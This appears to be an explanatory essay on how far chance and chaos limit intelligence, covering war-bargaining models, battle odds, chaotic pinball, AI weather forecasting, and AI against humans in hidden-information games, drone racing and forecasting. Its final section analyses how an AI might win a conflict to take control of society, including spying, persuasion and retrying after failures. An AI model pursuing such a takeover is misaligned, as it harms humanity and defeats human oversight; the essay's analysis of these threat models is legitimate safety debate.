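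*Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrects Gartzke's earlier calculation of the chance of war. In the example, two states divide $100. State B's cost of war is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $50, and only B knows it. State A makes a single demand, and B accepts it or fights. Gartzke had calculated a 50% chance of war, but he had ignored A's own cost of fighting, which makes A more cautious. With that cost included, A's best demand is $65. That leaves B with $35, so B fights only if its cost is below $15, which happens 30% of the time. Because the chance of war depends on costs that researchers can rarely measure, Coletta and Gartzke doubt that anyone could test the theory by counting how many crises become wars.

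The same calculation shows that when A is stronger, it can't demand more than the whole prize, and a weak opponent has little to gain from fighting.

| A's chance of winning a war | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $65 | 30% |
| 75% | $90 | 30% |
| 90% | $100 | 20% |
| 95% | $100 | 10% |
| 99% | $100 | 2% |

If A has a 95% chance of winning, for example, B expects to gain $5 from a war, less its costs, so even when A demands everything, B fights only if its costs are below $5. Suppose the five kinds of dispute in the table are equally common. A would win 82% of the time if all of them led to war, but it wins only 73% of the wars that take place, because the most lopsided disputes usually end without one. A study of only the wars would therefore underestimate how much strength matters.

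Similar selection probably happens within wars, since a commander who expects to lose a battle will avoid it if possible.

This selection is far from complete. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states cannot always trust each other to keep agreements. A strong state that expects a weaker rival to overtake it may attack now because the rival could break any promise later. Such a war can be very one-sided. Gartzke considers such wars intense but rare, though he also cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

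Unequal conflicts are not always rare. A weaker side will fight against long odds if it would otherwise lose everything, or if it cares much more about the prize. Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study with their better measure of power and found that conflict is always most likely when the state that benefits least from the existing arrangement is much stronger than the other.

### When one side is far stronger

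Hwang's two estimates differ most for lopsided battles. To win 99% of the time, an army would need to be nearly 700 times as strong as its opponent at the seventeenth-century value of r, but only 3.8 times as strong at the Second World War value. A tenfold advantage in headcount helps much less than a tenfold advantage in combat power, because many of the extra men may be badly trained, badly led or unable to reach the fighting.

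The seventeenth-century figure is also uncertain. Given the margin of error in r, an army with ten times as many men might win 75% to 90% of its battles. Outnumbered armies tend to avoid battle, so the data probably include few fights this unequal. If so, the estimate relies on a formula fitted mostly to more even battles.

The stronger side in a war usually gets more than one chance to win. If it has twice as many men and a 62% chance of winning each battle, it would win most of a series of seven independent battles about 75% of the time. Real battles are not independent, because a beaten army starts the next one weaker and with lower morale. An epidemic or an ally's change of sides can also affect a whole campaign.

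Records from the air war hint at a limit to how far skill could protect a pilot. German pilots' defeat rate stayed at about 3% per fight between their eleventh and thirtieth recorded fights, and Simkin and Roychowdhury suggest that this was the lowest rate any pilot had. If so, even the best pilots won at most about 97% of recorded fights and had only a 40% chance of surviving thirty of them. Engine trouble or an unseen attacker might have killed anyone. But these pilots flew broadly similar aircraft, so the records cannot show whether a much better machine would have lowered the risk further.

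Some of the most one-sided battles went against the larger army. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian force of about 25,000 with machine guns and modern artillery faced roughly twice as many Mahdist soldiers. It killed more than 10,000 of them and lost about 50 men. A forecast from troop numbers would have been badly wrong, yet the result owed little to luck. In 1991, an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army, one of the largest in the world, out of Kuwait in about 100 hours of ground fighting.

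Stronger sides also lose wars without much bad luck. The United States was far richer and better armed than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but withdrew from both without achieving its aims. In both wars, its opponents were willing to bear heavy losses for longer than the United States was willing to keep fighting. Hirshleifer's contestant similarly stops short of near-certain victory because the prize isn't worth the extra effort.

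## Does chaos limit what any intelligence can achieve?

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone, however intelligent, can predict certain systems. It limits what they can achieve only when success requires such predictions, and often it doesn't.

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, which can happen even when its rules contain no randomness. Nobody can measure the starting state perfectly, so the error in any forecast grows until the forecast is no better than a guess.

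### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how quickly this happens in a simplified pinball machine. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The ball moves without friction, and the aim is to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Let b be the distance by which the ball's path misses the centre of a disk, and θ the angle between that path and a line at right angles to the disk's surface where the ball hits. Then b = R sin θ. A small error db in the ball's position therefore becomes an error of db/(R cos θ) in the angle. The bounce doubles this error, and the ball then travels at least the distance L before it hits another disk. So

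new error ≥ 2L × db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) × db = 5 × db

The error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm. That is more than half the 4 cm width of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disk could miss it completely. Heninger describes the error as the size of the disks, which slightly overstates it.

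| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error exceeds a disk's radius |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 7 |
| 1 millionth of a millimetre | 11 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely gains only about four bounces.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit set by quantum mechanics, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. For something as heavy as a pinball, the quantum limit is much smaller. An 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second could in principle start with an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about ten more predictable bounces. The width of an atom is still a reasonable practical limit, since the ball and disks are made of vibrating atoms. The number of predictable bounces is small under either limit.

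### From pinball to people

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even a mind with unlimited thinking power and memory, if it still has to obey the laws of physics, might be hardly better than humans at some tasks. Humans may already be almost perfect at the task, as in noughts and crosses, or the task may be so hard that nobody can do it well. They argue that predicting a chaotic system is often a task of the second kind, so proving that a system is chaotic also shows that it offers diminishing returns to intelligence.

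Some things about a chaotic system can be predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but the average for the month is easy to guess. However, some chaotic systems switch between different patterns of behaviour, and then even the averages may be unpredictable.

People may be partly chaotic too. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), from AI Impacts, which also published Heninger's essays, finds both chaotic and orderly behaviour at every scale from molecules to societies. The group's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds that where neurons behave chaotically, errors typically start to grow in less than a second. Even a near-perfect copy of a brain would then soon stop matching the original, so a superintelligence couldn't manipulate someone by testing sentences on a simulated copy and picking the one that worked. It might have to rely on rules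 of thumb about how people behave. This may be a weak limit, since advertisers and swindlers have only such rules and often succeed.

### Longer horizons, smaller advantages

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, apply a similar idea to leadership. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or winning a game of chess, from long-term ones, such as choosing a company's strategy for the next decade. They expect AI to surpass humans at many short-term tasks, but argue that superior information processing is worth less as the horizon grows.

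They illustrate this with a sketch of forecast error against time. Error grows as forecasts extend further ahead, until it reaches the level of some simple rule of thumb. After that, even the most sophisticated forecaster can't beat the rule. In their main example, the weather, a detailed simulation is far better than the historical average for tomorrow but no better for a day next month. They think economic forecasts behave in much the same way.

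In pinball, a better forecaster's advantage is greatest when predicting an intermediate number of bounces ahead. Suppose one forecaster knows the ball's starting position to within a millimetre and another to within a thousandth of a millimetre. Both can predict the first bounce, only the one with the finer measurement can predict the fifth, and neither can predict the tenth.

Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer might be much better than a human engineer, but that an AI chief executive would have little or no advantage over a human one with AI advisers. They support this with Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations, which Dal Bó and colleagues compiled. The scores range from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

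| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
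| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors score higher than all three groups of chief executives but earn less. Barak and Edelman argue that if the skill the test measures were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. They don't, since chief executives of large firms average 6.7, and people from the top 0.1% would nearly all score 9.

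The scores show that employers and voters don't choose leaders mainly for this skill, but it could still be useful to a leader. Chief executives of larger firms have higher scores and earn more, the opposite of what one would expect if cognitive skill mattered less in jobs with longer horizons.

When a job requires several talents, the people in it will also have lower average scores on each one. If a profession admits the top 1% of people by test score alone, their average score will be about 2.7 standard deviations above the population's. If it instead admits the top 1% on the sum of four unrelated and equally important talents, one of which the test measures, the average falls to 1.3. AI Impacts makes this point about charisma. Medical schools, by contrast, choose students largely by their grades, so we should expect doctors to do well on tests.

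The Swedish scores also cover only the human range, so they cannot show how a mind far above that range would do as a chief executive. Similarly, results from a league of evenly matched teams are little help in predicting how often a much stronger team would win.

It is also unclear whether leaders have longer time horizons than scientists. One reader of Barak and Edelman pointed out that the mathematician Richard Hamilton spent years on a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture before Grigori Perelman completed it.

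### Does the argument rule out human success?

Critics replied that these arguments, if they worked, would apply to people too. Chaotic systems are common, and humans can't predict them, yet humans have built cities, eradicated smallpox and landed on the moon. So it must be possible to achieve a great deal without being able to predict chaotic systems.

Showing that a superintelligence could do little more than people can would require showing that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. Chaos theory gives no reason to think they have. The claim would also have to be reconciled with the further progress that most people expect from human science.

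Defenders of the chaos argument can fairly reply that they meant only to show that ceilings exist, and Heninger and Johnson do say that many tasks leave plenty of room above human ability. But that doesn't show how many of the tasks that matter in practice have low ceilings.

AI Impacts also disagrees with part of Barak and Edelman's argument. Even in a chaotic system, finding the best rules of thumb and learning to use them may take great skill. The benefit of each further increase in intelligence declines, but not necessarily to zero. AI Impacts therefore thinks it unlikely that humans using narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence.

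People can succeed at long-term goals without being able to make accurate long-term forecasts. A backgammon master can't predict the next roll of the dice but beats a beginner in nearly every match to 11 points, because small advantages in each decision add up. Similarly, a chief executive who can't foresee the next ten years might still do well over that time by making slightly better choices each month, especially if the results of one choice arrive in time to guide the next. Poor forecasting is a greater limit when leaders must commit to a plan they can't change.

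### Prediction and control

Pinball takes considerable skill. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They mostly avoid the disks, where the ball's path is chaotic. Heninger thinks this supports the argument because players succeed by staying out of the unpredictable part of the board, while the critics think it refutes the argument because the limit of 12 bounces hardly affects the score.

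Nobody can predict the ball's path between the disks for long, and a player who had to keep it there without touching it would do badly. But professionals play consistently well with a strategy that doesn't depend on predicting that path, which disproves Heninger's claim that one cannot plan such a strategy if one cannot predict what will happen.

A player who could touch the ball between bounces wouldn't need to avoid the disks either. If the player can locate the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back on course after each bounce, the error grows to about half a millimetre before the next bounce, and the player then corrects it. The ball can stay between the disks indefinitely. Predicting 12 bounces in advance would require measurements a million times more precise.

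Sensitivity to small differences even makes such a system easier to steer. Moving the ball by a thousandth of a millimetre shifts it by about 1.6 cm six bounces later. But the player has to know which way to push, and placing the ball to within a millimetre after six bounces would require knowing its starting position to within about 64 millionths of a millimetre. The player can therefore use small pushes to steer the ball only as far ahead as they can predict its path. To control it for longer, they must keep measuring and correcting.

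Some unstable systems can even be stabilized without any measurement or prediction. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down falls over at the slightest disturbance, but it will stay upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

To control a chaotic system, however, a player must be able to reach it, act quickly enough and push hard enough. A player who loses contact with the system soon loses control of it. AI Impacts gives the example of seeding clouds to change the weather, which would need daily adjustments as new errors grew.

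An opponent makes this harder, because both sides can push the ball, and a weaker opponent who reacts quickly may undo a clever intervention before its effect has grown. An opponent can also choose moves at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. Correcting errors as they appear doesn't help when the first error is fatal. These conditions are more relevant to whether an AI could seize power than the number of bounces that can be predicted.

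### How much better can weather forecasts get?

The argument from chaos applies only to irreducible uncertainty, which no better information or reasoning could remove. In practice it is hard to tell how much of today's uncertainty is irreducible. A pinball located by a camera to within a tenth of a millimetre becomes unpredictable after four bounces, but the limit set by atoms is twelve. A forecaster who took four as the limit would underestimate it by a factor of three.

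Weather forecasting is the best test of this outside a toy example, because forecasters regularly compare their predictions with what happened. Meteorologists have long held that forecasts of a particular day's weather can't be useful more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this limit to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, whose early model of the atmosphere had errors that doubled every five days.

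If errors always doubled every five days, halving the starting error would always gain five more days, and there would be no fixed limit until one reached the scale of atoms. In 1969 Edward Lorenz proposed something worse, that small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, and each smaller step takes two thirds as long as the step above it. Even an infinitely small error then reaches the largest systems after

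5 + 3.3 + 2.2 + ... = 15 days

Better measurements could never extend the forecast past that point. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it would be a much firmer limit than the one in pinball. Later studies that Vonich and Hakim review put the limit somewhat later, for instance at 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

Forecasts are still improving within this limit. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based model is the usual standard of comparison, put its AI forecasting system into regular use on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The AI system learns from records of past weather instead of solving physical equations. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI system's errors were 5 to 15% lower than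 the physics model's for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, it gave up to one extra day of warning. It also predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones much better, though it tended to underestimate their strength. After an upgrade in 2026, ECMWF reported that the AI system also forecast waves and snow cover better than the physics model.

The AI system isn't better in every comparison. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared an AI ensemble with a physics-based one. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points that shows how uncertain the outcome is. The physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every horizon studied. Statistical corrections to both removed much of the difference, and the remaining difference was mostly in the first few days.

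The success of AI weather forecasting surprised many researchers because an earlier estimate had seemed to rule it out. By that estimate, forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, while today's models learn from about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and see what happened next. People had treated it as a limit on all methods, but it applied only to this one, which neural networks don't use.

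Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer a further explanation. AI weather models learn from data that leave out small, fast disturbances such as individual gusts, so they learn the average effect of these disturbances on large weather systems without simulating the disturbances themselves, whose errors would grow quickly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on four versions of an AI model called Pangu-Weather. Forecasts from the version that runs in 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days, while those from the version that runs in one-hour steps, and so learned from more detailed data, stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

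They found the same in a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables reproduced the system's rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained only on the slow ones. A forecaster who wants to predict only large-scale weather may do better by ignoring most of the chaos, somewhat as a pinball professional does by avoiding the disks.

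Vonich and Hakim claim that the two-week limit may be too low. They took GraphCast, another AI weather model, and searched for small changes to its starting conditions that would have made its forecasts for 2020 more accurate. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere. Forecasts from the adjusted starting conditions had 86% less error after ten days and stayed useful for 27.5 days.

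The search used the weather that actually followed, which no forecaster could know, so these were not real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim conclude that starting conditions exist from which a model can follow the real atmosphere for about a month, so rapidly growing small errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought. But the search may instead have found starting points that make up for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting points to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They accept that some of the gain is specific to GraphCast. AI models of this type also lack the butterfly effect, so their ability to stay on course for a month is weak evidence that the atmosphere is predictable for that long.

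Forecasts for three or four weeks ahead are also improving, but they usually give the odds of a warm or wet week instead of the weather on a particular day. Slow influences such as ocean temperatures make those odds predictable even when the daily weather isn't. In *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), a machine-learning correction to ECMWF's physics model improved its week-four forecasts of extreme weather more than the standard correction did. Precipitation forecasts improved in 96% of the areas the study divided the globe into, and temperature forecasts in 85%. On 20 November 2025, a related system forecast a severe cold spell in the eastern United States in mid-December, which ECMWF's corrected model missed. That one success could be luck, but the gains across the globe are harder to explain by luck.

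## How have AI systems fared against people where chance matters?

AI systems now beat the best human players at several games with hidden information, but they still lose often. They score between 55% and 85% against these players, counting a draw as half a win. Drone races between AI systems and champion pilots are roughly even, and AI systems have almost caught up with professionals in forecasting tournaments.

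AI systems do much better against people at chess and Go, which have no luck or hidden information. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started from random play and within 24 hours was better than any human at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Leading chess programs now have ratings above 3,500, while no person has ever reached 2,900. The ratings are only roughly comparable, but a lead of 600 points means an expected score of 97%, and most of the missing 3% would come from draws.

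Programs can still lose at games without chance, such as Go, because of their own flaws. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. Better training could in principle remove such a flaw. Hidden information is harder to overcome, because a better player can infer some of it from the opponent's behaviour but cannot infer a choice the opponent made at random. An AI system's losses therefore show a lasting limit only when they come from uncertainty that no player could reduce.

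### Drone racing

In drone racing, pilots fly small aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. Most of the noise in the results comes from crashes.

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, raced their autonomous drone, Swift, against three human champions. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track, which the pilots had a week to practise on. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its total was 15 wins in 25 races, and a drone no better than its opponents would do at least as well 21% of the time. The times are stronger evidence that Swift was faster. Its best race time was half a second ahead of any human's, and its laps were faster on average and more consistent.

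Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting a gate, four from colliding with the other drone, and two from being slower. Swift had two weaknesses that were not a matter of luck. Kaufmann and colleagues had not trained it to fly on after a crash, as human pilots often can. It also ignored its opponent and flew as fast as it could even when well ahead, whereas a pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid crashing.

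At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone used one camera and motion sensors, with no outside tracking equipment at any stage. The developers of Swift, an earlier racing drone, had needed such equipment to collect training data.

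Crashes mattered more than speed in this tournament too. The Delft drone finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, and both opponents failed to finish. In the final, neither drone finished. Two other AI teams lost to human pilots because their drones didn't complete the course.

Even a winning drone could be unreliable. The Delft team's records show that the controller that won a separate time trial completed five of its seven flights. At that rate, a drone would finish three flights in a row only 36% of the time. Both crashes happened because the drone accelerated too hard for its sensor to measure. When the team replaced the faulty readings with predictions from a model of the drone, the drone completed all three remaining flights. The team also later fixed the loose camera cables that had caused two other crashes.

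A fast drone can also trade some speed for safety. The team's slowest controller needed about 23 seconds and completed 88% of its 43 flights. The best human time from the semi-finals onwards was 19.14 seconds, so a controller that took 18 seconds would have beaten any of those pilots if it finished.

A human won the next season's final, in January 2026. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how Minchan Kim beat a drone from the team TII Racing by five heats to four. Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi Drone Championship highlights advances in autonomous flight* reports that the same team had recorded the fastest autonomous lap. Kim often let the drone take the lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover.

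Nine heats are too few to show which side was better. A drone that won 60% of heats on average would still lose a best-of-nine final 27% of the time. A member of the TII team blamed the team's losses on the drone's inability to recover from a crash, and said that unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from nearby drones could also upset its sensors. Kim flew through the same turbulence, so it can be overcome. *On Your Own* (2025) lists races that mix human-piloted and autonomous drones among the field's unsolved problems.

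### Games with hidden pieces

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A player learns what an enemy piece is only when two pieces fight. The game has no dice, but there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, reported that their program DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, which placed it third there. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this overstated its strength. Most strong players had already left Gravon, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won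 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, has overtaken DeepNash. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, who won one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee. In demonstration games at the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 and lost 2. The computing power used to train it cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

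The table compares Ataraxos with AI systems for other games that hide information. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, players spread armies across a map they can only partly see. Barrage is a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side.

| Game | Opponent | AI system's wins, losses and draws | AI system's score |
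|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Pim Niemeijer | 15, 1, 4 | 85% |
| Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | 16, 4, 0 | 80% |
| Generals.io | Strongest two players | 189, 67, 0 and 32, 18, 0 | 74% and 64% |
| Barrage, with search | Pim Niemeijer | 31, 14, 5 | 67% |
| Barrage, without search | Pim Niemeijer | 26, 21, 3 | 55% |

The Fog of War result comes from *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025). Straka, Lisý and Schmid report the Generals.io results in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their agent also ranked first in all ten weekly standings while it played on the game's public ladder.

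Even the 85% in Stratego corresponds to a lead of only about 300 Elo points, half the gap between chess programs and people. Sokota and colleagues explain that strong Stratego players must randomise a lot to keep their pieces hidden, so a competent player beats a top one more often than in chess. If an opponent is equally likely to have hidden the flag in either of two corners, intelligence can't reveal which. The same limit applies in rock-paper-scissors and to poker programs.

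But that can't explain all of the programs' losses, because better programs have lost less often. DeepNash won 68% of its demonstration games at world championships, and Ataraxos later won 95%, though against different players. In Barrage, Sokota and colleagues tested a version that chose its moves directly, then one that searched ahead by playing out possible continuations. The program scored 55% against Niemeijer without search and 67% with it, although he had 50 games to study its style before the second series. The improvement could still be luck, since it is only a little larger than the typical error in comparing two 50-game series. The evidence is firmer in full Stratego, where adding search raised the program's rating by about 120 points.

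The remaining losses are therefore a mixture of luck and imperfect play, and nobody knows in what proportion. Barrage results are probably closer partly because the game is shorter and forces players to take more risks, just as short poker tournaments depend more on luck than long ones. In all these games, playing repeatedly helps the stronger player, provided that the opponent doesn't find a weakness. A player who wins 74% of games, as the Generals.io agent did against one opponent, will win a best-of-nine series about 94% of the time.

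### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters compete by giving probabilities for future events, and they score more points the higher the probability they gave to what happened. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting website, projected in February that AI systems would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. AI systems have improved faster than that projection suggests.

In a tournament that ran from January to April 2026, Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best AI systems into another. It compared the two on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. To score a team on a question, it divided the probability the team gave the actual outcome by the probability the other team gave it, then multiplied the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. The AI team's average score was −1.25, which means that it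 typically gave the outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the teams may have been equally good.

In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team scored −20.03, or about 18% less probability. The gain since is about four times its standard error, so luck with the questions is unlikely to explain it. Individual professionals still did better than individual AI systems in 2026, taking nine of the top ten places on the shared questions.

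AI systems have since beaten people in a public contest. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that they came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. It adds that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a blog post by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Both cite a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that AI systems had caught up with skilled human forecasters on a separate set of questions. The professionals therefore no longer have the clear lead they had in 2025, but there is no firm evidence yet that AI systems are better than the best people.

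### How much of a forecasting ranking is luck?

Luck decides much of the order at the top of a single tournament. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 50% and another says 60%, and the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If it happens, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.16. If it doesn't, they are 0.25 and 0.36. The worse forecaster gains 0.09 or loses 0.11, each half of the time, so the better forecaster has an edge of 0.01 per question with a standard deviation of 0.10. After N questions, the square-root law gives

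chance that the better forecaster is ahead ≈ Φ(0.01 × √N / 0.10)

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives a forecaster who is 10 points off a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

The best forecaster is less likely to win in a large field, because many slightly weaker forecasters each have a chance to be lucky. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with about 100 questions and many entrants, and found that the winner is often not one of the most accurate forecasters.

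The spring 2026 tournament fits this pattern. Metaculus reports that the top ten AI systems had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with 95% confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide. That implies a standard error of about 2.2 points for each system, almost the same as the standard deviation of the ten averages. Luck alone could therefore explain the order within the top ten, but not their lead of about seven standard errors over the average entrant, who scores zero on this scale.

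Prediction markets, where people bet on events, have the same problem. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. In a fair market, any one trader has at most a one in 55,000 chance of doing that by luck, but someone in a large crowd of traders may, as with the flying aces.

AI systems also make avoidable mistakes. Telling the Future notes that they can't read some web pages that people can, and are sometimes too confident. Fixing such faults would improve their forecasts, but the same irreducible uncertainty about events limits the accuracy of both people and AI systems, and nobody knows how close either is to that limit.

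Skill at predicting events doesn't guarantee skill at predicting the effects of a decision. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts consulted for the article thought AI systems still trailed the best human forecasters on these questions, and the institute is preparing a new test.

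## Would noise stop a far more intelligent AI from winning a conflict?

Noise might well save humanity in a conflict that an AI had to win at the first attempt. It offers much less protection against an AI that can fail with little consequence and try again, or one with so little to lose that it will accept poor odds. Nobody has seen an AI try to take control of a society, so people on both sides of the debate argue from games, simulated tests and simple models.

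### The case for luck

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, argued that intelligence need not overcome a large disadvantage in resources. The post set off a long dispute on LessWrong, where one commenter went further. Because people act under so much uncertainty, the commenter argued, an advantage in intelligence matters only on average over a very long time and might not matter in one limited contest, such as a struggle for world domination. Barak and Edelman's argument about long time horizons supports a similar conclusion.

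The square-root law helps the better side only over many rounds, and a conflict that ends in the AI's shutdown or humanity's defeat has no further rounds. The weaker side can also gamble, as trailing hockey teams do. People might, for instance, cut the power to every large data centre at once. Another reader pointed to facts that calculation could not reveal, such as the positions of nuclear submarines. An AI might learn some of these by spying, but it could not deduce a position the crew had chosen at random.

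Suppose that chance events settle 40% of such conflicts and help each side equally often. As in the coin-flip game, the AI can then win at most 1 − 0.4/2, or 80%, of them. To lower that ceiling to 55%, chance would have to settle 90% of the conflicts. Battle records give little support for so large a share. Even in Hwang's seventeenth-century estimate, which is uncertain, an army with ten times as many men wins well over 55% of the time.

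### The case for intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds one with today's methods. They use chess to illustrate their view of intelligence in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, their book's website. Magnus Carlsen would probably beat you even after giving up a rook, unless you are a chess master. So one way to understand his greater skill is that he can win with fewer resources. The wider the gap in skill, the more pieces he must give up to make the game even.

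Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there are things a superintelligence would not know, such as the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. But they argue that people could not tell whether its estimate was too high or too low, because it would already have allowed for any point they could think of. They compare this to share prices, which are often wrong although few people can say in which direction. If they are right, noise would sometimes defeat the AI's plans, but people could rarely tell in advance where, so they could not easily plan around it.

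This may not hold in every situation. The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives a position in which one side has extra pieces but no way to use them. Humans can easily see that it is a draw, but Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluates it as winning for the side with the extra pieces. Stockfish would still beat any human in an ordinary game, and the post predicts that an AI with similar blind spots could win a fight for control of the future. Blind spots matter more if an opponent can steer the game towards them, as Pelrine did against KataGo.

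The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues that small advantages can have large consequences in competition. A player who is slightly better at choosing each move in chess is almost certain to win the game. Longer matches widen the margin further. In 2016 the program Komodo had a rating of 3358, and Carlsen's peak was about 2882. Elo's formula gives Komodo 94% in one game, and the chance that it wins at least three games out of five is

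1 − (10 × 0.06³ × 0.94² + 5 × 0.06⁴ × 0.94 + 0.06⁵) ≈ 99.8%

The 94% is an expected score that includes draws, so the result is approximate. Gwern was answering people who expect computational limits to keep AI weak, but the calculation applies equally to luck.

A war happens only once, but the two sides make thousands of decisions in it, just as a single tennis match contains many points. Gwern observes that a person's intelligence has little to do with how any one day's decisions turn out, but over a lifetime the noise cancels and the benefits accumulate. An AI could gain in the same way if it survived its early mistakes and if luck affected each decision mostly independently of the others. But one wrong belief about how governments would react might spoil hundreds of decisions at once.

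### Playing without a queen

titotal tried to measure how many resources an advantage in intelligence is worth. With a rating of about 1100, titotal played Stockfish 14, whose rating is about 3549, with some of Stockfish's pieces missing. In an even game, Elo's formula gives a player like titotal about one chance in 1.3 million.

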